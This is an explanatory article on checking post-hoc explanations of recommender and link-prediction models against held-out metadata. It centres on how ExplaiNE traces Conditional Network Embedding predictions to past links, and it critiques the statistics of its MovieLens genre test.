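# Checking explanations of recommendations and link predictions against metadata the model never saw

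## Recommenders, link predictors and why their explanations are hard to check

A recommender system predicts which items, such as films, songs or products, a person will want. Some recommenders use descriptions of the items. Others use only records of who watched, bought or rated what. Their recommendations are harder to explain because the input contains no information about plot, cast or genre. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain a recommendation after it is made, for example by identifying the previously watched films that led to it.

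A common way to judge those explanations is to compare them with held-out metadata, which are labels on items or people, such as film genres or authors' research areas, that neither the model nor the explanation method receives. If the reasons given for recommending an action film are other action films, the explanation seems to make sense, and the method cannot have produced it by copying the genre labels.

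### Learning from a table of who watched what

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) distinguishes content filtering, which uses item descriptions, from collaborative filtering, which uses only users' past behaviour. Genre can serve as held-out metadata only for a collaborative filter, because a content filter may have taken genre as input.

An invented record of six people and five films shows how a model can sort films without any description of them. A 1 means the person has watched the film.

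| | Alien | The Thing | Halloween | Notting Hill | Love Actually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Femi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of the first three films have at least two viewers in common, and so do the last two films. A film from the first group and one from the second share at most one viewer, who is always Eva. Someone who knows the films will call the groups horror and romantic comedy, but neither term is in the table. Other descriptions fit just as well. The first three films came out between 1978 and 1982, and Hugh Grant appears in the other two.

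Matrix factorization, the technique that Koren and colleagues describe, represents this overlap in audiences by giving every film a short list of numbers and every user a list of the same length. The predicted score for a user and a film is the dot product of their lists, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose the three horror films get (1, 0) and the two comedies (0, 1), while Ana, Ben and Chloe get (1, 0) and Dev, Eva and Femi get (0, 1). These lists reproduce 27 of the 30 cells. One of the three misses, the score of 0 for Eva and Halloween, is a plain error. The other two, Halloween for Ben and Love Actually for Femi, are the recommendations.

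In practice a computer finds the numbers by making the errors as small as possible. With r_ui for the rating that user u gave item i, q_i for the item's list and p_u for the user's, training minimises

Σ (r_ui − q_i · p_u)² + λ(‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖²)

over all the ratings that exist. The term with λ penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting accidents of the training data. Real models use perhaps 20 to 100 numbers per item.

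Such a list is an embedding. It represents a user or an item as a point in space, and items with similar audiences tend to end up close together. Koren and colleagues fitted such a model to Netflix ratings and plotted the films along the two most important dimensions. The first had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience (Freddy vs. Jason) at one end, and dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads (Sophie's Choice, Moonstruck) at the other. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Both dimensions are easy to recognise, but neither corresponds to a catalogue genre. The first, for example, has comedies at both ends.

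Taste is also only part of a prediction. Koren and colleagues give the example of predicting how Joe, a critical viewer, would rate Titanic. The average film gets 3.7 stars, Titanic averages 0.5 more, and Joe usually rates films 0.3 lower than other people do, so the model starts from 3.9 stars before considering Joe's preferences. An explanation that points to particular films Joe has liked can account only for the difference between 3.9 and the final prediction.

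Link prediction describes the same task in terms of networks. A network consists of nodes and the links between them, and a link predictor scores how likely two nodes are to have a link that is missing from the data or has yet to form. The film table becomes a network if users and films are nodes and each viewing is a link, so a recommender is a link predictor between users and items. Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2019) note in *ExplaiNE* that older link predictors used simple statistics such as the number of neighbours two nodes share. Such a statistic can itself serve as the explanation ("you have nine friends in common"). Predictors that use embeddings typically predict better, but the two nodes' embeddings are lists of numbers, which give a person no such reason.

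### Past films and internal features as reasons

A few recommenders need no separate explanation. Afchar, Melchiorre and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Music Recommender Systems*, give the example of a system that recommends artists because they resemble artists the user has played. Stating that rule explains the system. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure applied to a finished model. It works on systems already in use, but Afchar and colleagues point out that it needs an additional check against the model. Zanon, Rocha and Manzato (2023), in *Can Offline Metrics Measure Explanation Goals?*, report that some researchers prefer the word "justifications" for post-hoc explanations that work with any recommender, because such explanations do not reveal the recommender's exact logic.

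Many post-hoc methods explain a prediction with explaining items, which are past interactions that count as reasons for it. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) looks for the items in a user's history whose removal would reverse the order of two recommendations. Its explanations have the form "T ranks above C because the history contains x₁, x₂ and x₃, and without them C would rank above T." ExplaiNE (Kang and colleagues) also returns existing links, which it finds by calculating how much the predicted probability would fall if each link were slightly weaker.

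Explanations on commercial sites often also name something the two items share. Zanon and colleagues give the example "Because you watched Saving Private Ryan, starring Tom Hanks, watch Forrest Gump". The cast list is part of this explanation, so it can't also be used to test it. An explanation that names only items leaves all the metadata available for testing.

Other methods explain the model by giving its internal features a meaning. In the early Netflix example, the fitting procedure produced unlabelled dimensions, and people who knew the films saw what those at each end had in common. More recent work obtains features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Such an explanation might be that a certain feature stands for horror and was active when the model recommended Halloween to Ben.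 A feature's meaning is supposed to hold across all the predictions that involve it, whereas explaining items concern a single prediction.

### Why there is no answer key

A researcher can easily check predictions by hiding some of the viewings, training the model on the rest and counting how many of the hidden ones it recovers. There is no comparable test for explanations, because the data record that Ben watched Alien but not what Alien contributed to a score that depends on embeddings fitted to everybody's viewing at once. Kang and colleagues found no link-prediction datasets that include correct explanations.

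In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot supply the correct explanations, because if they understood the model well enough to mark its explanations, they would not need any. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against tests that rely on human labels of the right answer, because such labels reflect what people think the model ought to do, and an explanation method has to work for a model's mistakes as well.

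Some studies treat a user's written review as the true explanation of a recommendation, but *FIRE* (2025) argues that reviews are subjective and often emotional. Reviews are also written after the experience, and *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) notes that a Google Maps review may describe how a visit went and not why the person decided to go. That paper therefore also tests its explanations on REASONER, a dataset in which consumers gave their own reasons for individual choices. REASONER is probably the closest thing to a set of true explanations, but it records why people wanted an item, and the recommender may have ranked that item highly for quite different reasons.

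Zanon and colleagues reviewed 103 papers on explaining recommendations and found that the usual evidence for the explanations was either a few convincing examples or a metric that nobody had compared with users' perceptions. Afchar and colleagues cite a name for relying on examples, "you'll know it when you see it", and warn that it encourages confirmation bias.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

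An explanation can be evaluated for faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what produced the model's output, or for plausibility, which is how much sense it makes to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers conflate the two or never state which one they are measuring. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome when someone relies on it, such as a judge using software that predicts reoffending.

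*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations of film recommendations. One method in the comparison picks the films in a user's history that are most similar to the recommended film. The paper's own method, SPINRec, estimates how much each past film contributed to the model's score. The researchers removed the chosen films from the history step by step and checked whether the recommendation survived. For a matrix factorization model, the recommended film stayed in the top five 65% of the time, averaged over the steps, when the most similar films were removed first, and 41% of the time when SPINRec's choices were. So the most similar films were often not the ones the recommendation depended on.

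SPINRec had some advantage in this comparison because it generates several candidate explanations and keeps the one that scores best on a faithfulness metric. This selection accounts for little of the gap, since a simpler version without it came out at 42%. A greater weakness is that the comparison involved no human judges, so the claim that people would find the similar films plausible is a natural but untested assumption.

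Removing inputs is only an indirect test, because no one can observe a model's reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every measure of faithfulness for language models is a proxy with its own assumptions.

### Two datasets with labels to spare

When there are no known correct explanations to compare against, held-out metadata can be used instead, provided the labels are separate from the interactions. Kang and colleagues used two datasets that allow this.

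Kang and colleagues used the version of MovieLens that contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. GroupLens, the research group that publishes it, included only users with at least 20 ratings, and the average is about 106 per user. One file lists user, film, rating and time. Another lists genres as 19 yes-or-no fields (one of them "unknown"), and a film can have several. Training on the first file alone therefore withholds genre from the model. Kang and colleagues also dropped the star values, so one-star and five-star ratings became the same kind of link. Their model therefore predicts which films a user will rate, whether or not the user will like them.

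The other dataset comes from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science. Kang and colleagues took the 20,545 papers published up to 2017 in eight conferences and journals on machine learning and data mining, and linked any two people who had co-written at least one. The network has 23,359 authors and 66,597 links, or fewer than six co-authors per person on average, so there are far fewer past links to choose an explanation from than in MovieLens. The dataset has no genres, but explanations can instead be checked against each paper's full author list, which is missing from the network because it records only pairs of co-authors, and against outside knowledge of what the authors work on.

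### The check as an argument

For MovieLens the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Neither the model nor the explanation method received the genre labels. Kang and colleagues state this of both. The step assumes that there was no leakage, meaning no other route by which genre could have influenced the model, the explanation method or the choice of which results to report.

2. The explaining films match the recommended film in genre. To establish this, researchers need an agreement score, which is any number that expresses how well an explanation fits the held-out metadata, such as the share of genres that two films have in common. The assumption is that the score captures the kind of likeness that matters, and that the labels are fine enough to register it.

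3. The match is better than chance would give. Ben has watched nothing but horror, so any film from his history would match Halloween, however the method chose it. A chance comparison deals with this by computing the score that random picks, or a method that ignores the model, would get. It assumes that those picks differ from the real explanations only in lacking information about the model.

4. Therefore the explanations are sensible. This needs a premise about what a good explanation looks like, and Kang and colleagues provide one: an explaining film "should arguably have a similar list of genres" to the recommended film.

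They call the result "sensible", which describes plausibility. But they also write that metadata can yield "reasonable ground truth explanations", which sounds more like a standard of correctness. To conclude that the explanations are faithful as well as sensible, they would also have to assume that the model's scores depend on the past films that share a genre with the recommended one.

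## How ExplaiNE traces a prediction to past links

ExplaiNE explains a predicted link between nodes i and j by ranking i's existing links according to how far the predicted probability would fall if each one were slightly weaker. In the film data, i is a user, j is a recommended film, and each existing link connects the user to a film k that they have already rated.

Kang and colleagues later published a workshop version under a new title, *Explanations for network embedding-based link predictions* (2021). Its abstract presents the same method, with the same model as the main case. The accompanying code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms catalogues, lists the same four networks.

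### The model behind the predictions

That model is Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), which Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2018) introduced in *Conditional Network Embeddings*. CNE predicts links from the distance between two nodes' embeddings, whereas matrix factorization uses their dot product.

Before it considers distance, CNE gives each pair of nodes a prior probability p_ij, based on how many links each node has. A popular film and a very active user therefore start with a high probability of a link. CNE then assumes that the distances between linked nodes follow half of a bell curve, starting at zero with a spread of 1, and that the distances between unlinked nodes follow a wider half-curve with a spread of 2. With N₁ and N₂ for the heights of the two curves at distance d_ij, Bayes' rule gives

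P_ij = p_ij N₁(d_ij) / [p_ij N₁(d_ij) + (1 − p_ij) N₂(d_ij)]

The narrow curve is twice as high as the wide one at zero, so two nodes at the same point have twice their prior odds of a link. At a distance of 2, the odds are a little under half the prior odds. Popularity and activity therefore limit how high any prediction can go. As with Joe and Titanic, an explanation in terms of particular films covers only what the model adds to the prior odds.

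Training looks for the positions that make the actual network as probable as possible. With x_i for the position of node i, and a_il equal to 1 if i and l have a link and 0 if they don't, the direction in which moving i would improve the fit fastest is

F_i = γ Σ_l (x_l − x_i)(a_il − P_il)

where γ is 3/4 for spreads of 1 and 2. The terms of this sum behave like forces. Each linked node pulls i towards itself, and the pull is stronger if the node is far away or if the model gives the link a low probability. Each unlinked node pushes i away, more strongly if the model gives the missing link a high probability. At the best positions the forces cancel, so F_i is zero.

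### From a weaker link to a lower probability

Kang and colleagues give two reasons not to measure a link's effect by deleting it, retraining the model and comparing the predictions. Retraining once for every candidate link takes too long. Training also has many local optima, which are arrangements that no small movement improves, and deleting one link can move the whole embedding from one optimum to another. The change in probability would then be erratic and hard to interpret.

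ExplaiNE instead treats a_ik as a continuous variable and takes the derivative of P_ij with respect to it at the current value, a_ik = 1. Changing a_ik affects P_ij only by moving the points, so the chain rule splits the derivative into two factors: how P_ij changes as the points move, and how the points move as a_ik changes.

The first factor follows directly from the formula for P_ij. The probability rises fastest when i moves straight towards j. If the probability is already close to 0 or 1, moving i barely changes it.

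The second factor is harder because the positions come out of training, and no formula gives them in terms of a_ik. The implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus, gets around this. The forces cancel before the link weakens and must cancel again afterwards. Weakening the link upsets the balance by a known amount, so the points have to move just far enough to restore it. Let X stand for the coordinates of all the nodes, F for the forces on all of them, and H for the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to X, which is also the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the training objective. For F to stay at zero,

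∂F/∂a_ik + H · ∂X/∂a_ik = 0

and therefore

∂X/∂a_ik = −H⁻¹ · ∂F/∂a_ik

H plays the part of stiffness. If the forces change quickly as a point moves, a small movement is enough to restore the balance.

The theorem requires smooth forces, an embedding at an optimum and an invertible matrix H. In CNE, H has no inverse because shifting every point by the same amount leaves all the distances unchanged. This is harmless, and Kang and colleagues handle it with a pseudo-inverse, which excludes such shifts. In practice, the embedding is only approximately at an optimum, since CNE's training algorithm estimates the forces from a sample of nodes at each step.

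The same reasoning applies to other embeddings with a smooth training objective. Kang and colleagues derive the formula for LINE and sketch the steps for DeepWalk and node2vec, but all their experiments use CNE.

### Moving one point instead of all of them

H has a row and a column for every coordinate of every node, so with n nodes and d coordinates per node it is an nd by nd matrix. The computation needed to solve for the movements grows with the cube of nd. The MovieLens network has 2,625 nodes and Kang and colleagues used 16 dimensions, so H has 42,000 rows. For the co-authorship network, with 32 dimensions, H has almost 750,000 rows, and their computer ran out of memory.

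Kang and colleagues estimated that explaining a single MovieLens prediction exactly would take about 1.6 million seconds, or 19 days. The exact method need not be this slow. The estimate multiplies the time for one candidate, about ten minutes, by the number of nodes, though they also note that the slow step can be done once and reused for every candidate. But even ten minutes per recommendation would be impractical for a site with many users.

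A faster version of ExplaiNE considers only i's own links as candidates and holds every node except i fixed. The matrix to invert then shrinks to d by d, which is 16 by 16 for MovieLens. An explanation takes about 0.007 seconds on MovieLens and 0.02 seconds on the co-authorship network.

To justify using only i's links, Kang and colleagues computed exact derivatives for 100 characters in a network from the *Game of Thrones* books. The derivative averaged 0.005 for links that involved i and almost exactly zero for randomly chosen pairs of nodes that did not. But a random pair will rarely include j, and j's links determine its position just as directly as i's links determine i's. Leaving out j's links is a choice about what kind of explanation to give. A user sees films they have watched but not the other people who watched the recommended film, even though those people's viewings helped determine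 the film's position.

Holding the other nodes fixed is better justified. Weakening i–k directly changes the forces on i and k, but it affects j only through the movement of other nodes. Since P_ij depends only on the positions of i and j, the movement of i should account for most of the effect.

### The formula and its geometry

For CNE, the simplified derivative is

∂P_ij/∂a_ik = γ² P_ij(1 − P_ij) · (x_j − x_i)ᵀ (−H_i)⁻¹ (x_k − x_i)

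where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and H_i is the d by d matrix

H_i = γ I Σ_l (P_il − a_il) − γ² Σ_l P_il(1 − P_il)(x_l − x_i)(x_l − x_i)ᵀ

with I for the identity matrix. The factor γ² P_ij(1 − P_ij) is the same for every candidate, so it has no influence on the ranking. What matters is the arrow from i to the recommended film, the arrow from i to the watched film, and the stiffness matrix between them.

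Suppose first that H_i is a negative multiple of the identity, so i's point is equally stiff in every direction. The score is then proportional to the dot product of the two arrows. For example, suppose the user is at (0, 0) and the recommended film is at (2, 0), and consider three films the user has watched.

| Watched film | Score, up to a constant | Where the user's point moves if the link weakens | Probability of the recommended film |
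|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.2) | 3 | left and very slightly down | falls |
| (0, 2) | 0 | down | stays the same, for a tiny change |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | right | rises |

The film at (1.5, 0.2) is the explanation because it keeps the user near the recommended film. The film at (−1, 0) draws the user away from it. Kang and colleagues show both effects in a friendship network of 34 karate club members, where some of one member's friends move him closer to a predicted new friend and others move him farther away.

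A watched film can be the top explanation without being the closest to the recommended one. A watched film at exactly (2, 0) would score 4, but one at (4, 0) would score 8, because the pull of a link grows with distance. Kang and colleagues write that the best explanation lies "as far as possible in the direction of" the recommended film, as seen from the user.

If the user's point is stiffer in some directions than in others, the ranking of explanations can change. For example, if the recommended film is at (2, 2) and two watched films are at (2, 0) and (0, 1.5), the watched films score 4 and 3 under equal stiffness. If the user's point is four times as stiff horizontally as vertically, they score 1 and 3, so the second film becomes the better explanation even though the films are in the same positions. By the formula for H_i, stiffness is high in directions where many nodes have uncertain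 links to i, because P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half. The explanation therefore can't be reliably identified by looking at a plot of the embedding.

The derivation also holds the prior probability of i–j fixed, although weakening one of i's links would slightly reduce i's link count and therefore the prior. The count falls by the same amount whichever link weakens, so accounting for this should shift all the scores by similar amounts and rarely change their order.

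These formulas don't use genre, so any match in genre between the explaining films and the recommended film must come from the viewing records. A much simpler rule, such as choosing the watched films nearest to the recommended one, could produce the same match. A good match therefore would not show that the derivative had found anything this rule would miss.

### How close the fast version comes to the exact one

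Kang and colleagues compared the two versions on the *Game of Thrones* network, which has 796 characters and 2,823 links between characters whose names occur within 15 words of each other. The network is small enough to run the exact method with a two-dimensional embedding, which takes about a minute per prediction. For each character, they took the most probable new link and ranked the character's existing links as explanations for it.

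Both versions chose the same top explanation in all 796 cases, the same top three in 793 and the same top five in 789. The agreement on longer lists is less impressive, because 668 of the characters have ten or fewer neighbours, and any two lists of five from so few names will overlap heavily. Agreement on the top explanation is less likely to happen by chance, since a random choice for a character with ten neighbours would match one time in ten.

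They also compared complete rankings for each character's most probable existing link, using the normalized Kendall tau distance. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones. The mean distance between the fast and exact rankings was 0.05, against 0.51 for random rankings. The paper's supplement gives 0.008 and 0.49 for what seems to be the same comparison, without explaining the difference, but the fast and exact rankings are very close on either set of figures.

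These results support moving only one point, at least for a small network embedded in two dimensions. Kang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on MovieLens or the co-authorship network, whose embeddings have 16 and 32 dimensions.

The comparison also can't show what would happen if someone deleted a link and retrained the model, because both versions calculate the effect of a tiny change. A deletion changes a_ik from 1 to 0, and the slope at 1 may not predict the effect of the full change well. Deleting a link and retraining could also make the model jump to a different optimum, which ExplaiNE was designed to avoid. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*, compared a similar CNE calculation with retraining after adding or deleting one link, and the rankings agreed closely on five networks (0.97 to 0.996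 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But they ranked links by their total effect on all of the model's predictions, whereas an explanation concerns the effect on one prediction.

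## Comparing the genres of recommended films and explaining films

ExplaiNE's fast and exact versions could agree perfectly and still give explanations that make no sense to a person, so Kang and colleagues checked the explanations against film genres on MovieLens. They trained CNE on the 100,000 ratings, used ExplaiNE to explain one recommendation for each of the 943 users, and measured how well the genres of the explaining films matched those of the recommended film.

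### From five films to one p-value

Kang and colleagues went through the same steps for every user.

1. Out of the 1,682 films, they took the one with the highest predicted probability among those the user had not rated. This was the recommendation.
2. They ranked the films in the user's history with ExplaiNE and kept the top five.
3. They computed the Jaccard similarity between the recommended film's genres and those of each explaining film, which is the number of genres the two films share divided by the number of distinct genres they have between them. The average of the five values was the user's score.
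4. They drew 50 random sets of five films from the same user's history and scored each set against the recommended film in the same way.
5. They turned the comparison into a p-value, which is roughly the share of random sets that match the recommended film at least as well as ExplaiNE's five. If three of the 50 do, the p-value is 0.06.

A small p-value means that random picks from that user's history rarely match so well. Among 943 users, some p-values will be small by luck, so Kang and colleagues looked at all the p-values together. If ExplaiNE's choices had nothing to do with genre, its five films would be like a 51st random set, and their score would be equally likely to have any rank among the 51. The p-values would then follow a uniform distribution, with a tenth of users below 0.1 and half below 0.5.

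The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the departure from this pattern. Let F(t) be the share of users whose p-value is at most t. Under a uniform distribution F(t) equals t. The test statistic, in the general form given by Arnold and Emerson (2011), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions*, is the largest gap between the actual distribution and the expected one, which here means

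D = max over t of |F(t) − t|

For example, if 45% of users had a p-value of 0.2 or less, the gap at 0.2 would be 0.25, so D would be at least 0.25. Kang and colleagues found a D of 0.32. The p-value of this overall test was numerically zero, and they concluded that the explaining films are related in genre to the recommended ones.

### The first five users

Kang and colleagues list the genres for the first five users in the dataset, so readers can compute the scores by hand. The first user's recommendation was Batman (Action, Adventure, Crime and Drama), and the top explanation was Supercop (Action and Thriller). The two films share one of their five combined genres, so their similarity is 0.2. Batman Forever has three of Batman's four genres and adds Comedy, so its similarity to Batman is three out of five, or 0.6.

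| Recommended film | Explaining films in ExplaiNE's order, with Jaccard similarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Batman (Action, Adventure, Crime, Drama) | Supercop 0.20, Batman Forever 0.60, The Crow 0.17, Full Metal Jacket 0.40, Young Guns 0.17 | 0.31 |
| The Devil's Own (Action, Drama, Thriller, War) | Heat 0.40, Midnight in the Garden of Good and Evil 0.14, A Time to Kill 0.50, Liar Liar 0, Up Close & Personal 0.20 | 0.25 |
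| The Replacement Killers (Action, Thriller) | Spice World 0, Deep Rising 0.25, Deconstructing Harry 0, Fallen 0.67, Wag the Dog 0 | 0.18 |
| Murder at 1600 (Mystery, Thriller) | Liar Liar 0, Scream 0.33, Cop Land 0.25, Assignment 0.50, Conspiracy Theory 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Dumbo (Animation, Children's, Musical) | Fantasia 1, Cinderella 1, The Parent Trap 0.25, Alice in Wonderland 1, Jack 0 | 0.65 |

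Kang and colleagues describe the overlap as strong in every case except The Replacement Killers, where they call it decent. The caption for that film also states that "the top-ranked explanations have genres that overlap with the recommended movie". But the first-ranked explanation for this action thriller is Spice World, a musical comedy that shares no genre with it. Two of the other four explanations also have no genre in common with the film. The top explanation for Murder at 1600 is the comedy Liar Liar, which shares none of its genres. Since the score is a plain average, a mismatch in first place lowers it no more than a mismatch in fifth place, although a site that showed only one explanation would show the first.

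Six of the 25 explaining films share no genre with the recommended film, and five of those six opened in American cinemas within two months of it. Liar Liar opened in the same week as The Devil's Own and four weeks before Murder at 1600. The Replacement Killers and all five of its explaining films came out between December 1997 and February 1998, while GroupLens was collecting the ratings. This user's second recommendation was Titanic, from the same winter. The model may have been responding to the user's habit of watching new releases. In that case Spice World could be a faithful explanation, though the genre test would count it as a bad one. But this user may have watched little except new films, in which case any five from the history would show the same pattern.

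The scores in the table are hard to compare because the highest score an explanation can realistically get depends on the recommended film's labels. All five explanations for Batman are action films, the match that Kang and colleagues point out, but a film labelled only Action would score just 0.25 against Batman's four genres. Dumbo has three labels that often occur together on Disney cartoons, so a perfect match is easy to find. Fallen has both of The Replacement Killers' genres but loses a third of the possible score because it is also a mystery. Sharing a broad label such as Drama also counts as much as sharing a narrow one such as Western.

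Computing a separate p-value for each user deals with much of this. The random sets are compared with the same recommended film, using the same labels, as ExplaiNE's five films, so an awkward set of labels lowers both scores. The 0.31 for Batman may be an excellent score or an ordinary one, depending on what else the first user had watched. Kang and colleagues don't report the random scores for any of the five users.

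### Drawing from the user's films or from all films

The outcome also depends on where the random films come from. Suppose 60 of a user's 100 films are action films, compared with only 15% of the catalogue, and the model recommends another action film. Five films picked at random from the user's history will include three action films on average, while five picked from the catalogue will include fewer than one. A method that chose explanations at random from the user's history would therefore appear to find strong matches when compared with random films from the catalogue, simply because the user likes action films and the model has learned to recommend them.

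Drawing the random sets from the user's own films removes this advantage. ExplaiNE's explanations and the random sets then come from the same history, which is 60% action, so ExplaiNE scores higher only if it selects action films more reliably than random selection does. This comparison also removes part of the effect of popularity. Films with more ratings appear in more users' histories, so draws from histories contain better-known films than draws from the catalogue.

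Kang and colleagues ran both versions. D was 0.32 with draws from the user's own films and 0.42 with draws from all films. The first figure is in the main paper and the second is only in the supplement. The first comparison is more demanding and is the right one for judging an explanation method.

The difference of 0.10 is in the direction that a shared taste would produce, but it doesn't measure how much of the match comes from taste. Measuring that would require knowing how well random picks from the users' histories score against the catalogue. If random picks produced a D of 0.35, for example, a method with no insight into the model could achieve most of the 0.42.

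Controlling for taste makes it harder to distinguish an explanation method from chance, especially for users with narrow tastes. For Ben, the horror viewer in the invented film table, every possible set of explanations scores exactly 1 if all the films carry the single label Horror, so no method can beat chance. When a user has a varied history, a method can score much further above or below chance.

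### How much agreement a statistic of 0.32 implies

The overall p-value of numerically zero shows that the pattern is not a fluke, but it is a poor measure of the pattern's strength because it depends heavily on the number of users. The usual large-sample formula gives a p-value with about 80 zeros after the decimal point. The same D of 0.32 from only 20 users would have a p-value of roughly 0.03. With 943 users, a D of about 0.044 is enough for significance at the 5% level. ExplaiNE could therefore pass the test if its explanations matched in genre for one user in twenty and were no better than random for everyone else.

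D itself is more informative. Suppose that the explanations really match in genre for a share q of users, while for the others any match is due to chance. The p-values of the others are uniform. With G(t) for the share of the matching users whose p-value is at most t,

F(t) − t = q G(t) + (1 − q) t − t = q (G(t) − t)

G(t) is at most 1, so the surplus of small p-values is at most q(1 − t), and D is at most q. A D of 0.32 therefore suggests a real match for at least about a third of users.

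*Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses* (Meinshausen and Rice, 2006) derives a formal lower bound from this kind of reasoning. The work was motivated by a telescope survey that looks for small objects beyond Neptune by checking, billions of times a year, whether a star has briefly dimmed. The astronomers wanted to know how many of the dimmings were real, even if they could not tell which ones. One version of the bound subtracts a margin for noise, √(ln(2/α)/2n), where n is the number of tests and 1 − α is the confidence level. For 943 users and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.044, which leaves at least 28% of users.

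The bound can be higher, because Meinshausen and Rice also divide the gap by 1 − t, where t is the p-value at which the gap occurs. If the largest gap occurred at a p-value of 0.2, the share would be at least 0.32/0.8, or 40%, before the allowance for noise. Kang and colleagues do not report where the gap was largest. But the bound also assumes independent tests, and the 943 tests share one embedding and many of the same films. Liar Liar, for example, appears as an explanation for two of the first five users. The true margin for noise is therefore probably wider than 0.044.

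The true share is at least a third, but D does not indicate how much higher it is. Two hypothetical cases give the same D of 0.32. In the first, ExplaiNE beats all 50 random sets for 32% of users and does no better than chance for the rest. In the second, users' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.68, so ExplaiNE has a slight advantage for everyone, but very few users have a decisive one. About 35% of users would have a p-value of 0.05 or less in the first case, compared with 7% in the second. This difference would matter a great deal to a company that wanted to show explanations to its customers.

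D also doesn't measure how much better ExplaiNE's films match the recommended film's genres than random sets do. If the best random set scores 0.30, a user's p-value can be near zero whether ExplaiNE's films score 0.65 or 0.31. The natural measure of this difference is the average score of the explanations minus the average score of the random sets, in Jaccard units and with its spread across users. Kang and colleagues computed every number needed for this but reported neither average. The five scores that can be worked out from their examples average 0.34, but there are no random scores to compare them with.

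### Ties and fifty draws

With 50 random sets, the p-values move in steps of 0.02 and can be exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how often this happens by chance. Let b be the number of random scores, out of m, that are at least as high as the real one. If the real score is just another random draw and no two scores are equal, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m, so the fraction b/m is zero with probability 1/(m + 1). With 50 draws and 943 users, about 18 users would get a p-value of zero by chance.

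Phipson and Smyth recommend (b + 1)/(m + 1) instead, which has a minimum of 1/51 here, or just under 0.02. Kang and colleagues don't specify which formula they used, but the choice hardly affects their conclusion because it changes each p-value, and therefore D, by at most 0.02. Arnold and Emerson add that the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is conservative when the expected distribution has steps, so the steps alone would not create a false positive.

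The coarseness matters much more when judging which users got good explanations. If 5% of all possible random sets would match as well as ExplaiNE's, the p-value estimated from 50 draws can easily fall anywhere between 0 and 0.10. Because 50 draws cannot justify a p-value below 0.02, no user's result could remain significant after a standard correction for testing 943 users, which would require about 0.00005. The experiment therefore supports conclusions about the users as a group, but not about individual users.

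Ties between scores are a more serious problem. Films have few genres, so different sets often have the same average. The first user's third recommendation was The Secret of Roan Inish, whose only genre is Adventure. If it had been the top recommendation and one in ten of the user's films were adventures, about 59% of random sets would contain no adventure film and score zero. If ExplaiNE's five films also scored zero, its p-value would be 1 if ties count against it and 0.41 if they don't. For Ben, whose 50 random sets all tie with the explanation, the p-value would be 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

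Kang and colleagues do not state their rule for ties, and the two possible rules distort D in opposite directions. Counting ties against ExplaiNE makes the p-values too large, which hides part of any real match. Counting them in its favour makes the p-values too small, so users like Ben look like successes. The argument that D cannot exceed the share of users with a real match then fails, because it assumes uniform p-values for everyone else.

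Counting each tie as half is a common compromise, known as the mid-p-value. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, explain that ordinary p-values are too large on average when scores can tie, and that mid-p-values correct this. But mid-p-values are still not uniform. They bunch towards the middle, and Ben, for example, would get 0.5. Breaking ties at random restores a uniform distribution but adds noise. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) develops versions that add less noise.

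A simpler safeguard would be to repeat the procedure with five random films in place of ExplaiNE's. The resulting D would come from ties, steps and users who share films, so 0.32 could be compared with it instead of with zero. Ties seem unlikely to account for most of the 0.32, since most films have more than one genre and most users have dozens of films, but one such run would settle the question.

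### Testing the embedding and the explanation method together

The genre score tests the embedding and the explanation method together, because ExplaiNE's explanations depend on where CNE places the films. If films of the same genre lie close together, a user's films near the recommended one will tend to share its genre, and any method that favours nearby films will score well. If the embedding does not reflect genre, even a perfect explanation method will score no better than chance, because genre plays no part in the model's recommendations.

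A good result requires the embedding to reflect genre to some degree and the method to use the embedding. A programming error that scrambled ExplaiNE's rankings would have produced uniform p-values. An error that reversed them, so that ExplaiNE picked the films that draw the user away from the recommendation, would probably have produced too many large p-values. The test is therefore a worthwhile check that the method works roughly as intended. A bad result would be harder to interpret, since it could come from either the embedding or the method.

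Two studies of the same MovieLens ratings suggest how much the embedding could have learned about genre. Both looked for groups of films that share more viewers than expected by chance, counting only ratings of three stars or more. *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (2016) found seven main groups and describes several as combinations of genres. One group consists of family films with labels such as Animation, Children's, Fantasy and Musical. Another has marked horror traits. But a third contains films released in 1996, the year before GroupLens began collecting the ratings, and their genres range from comedy to science fiction. The paper's explanation is that users were curious about new releases.

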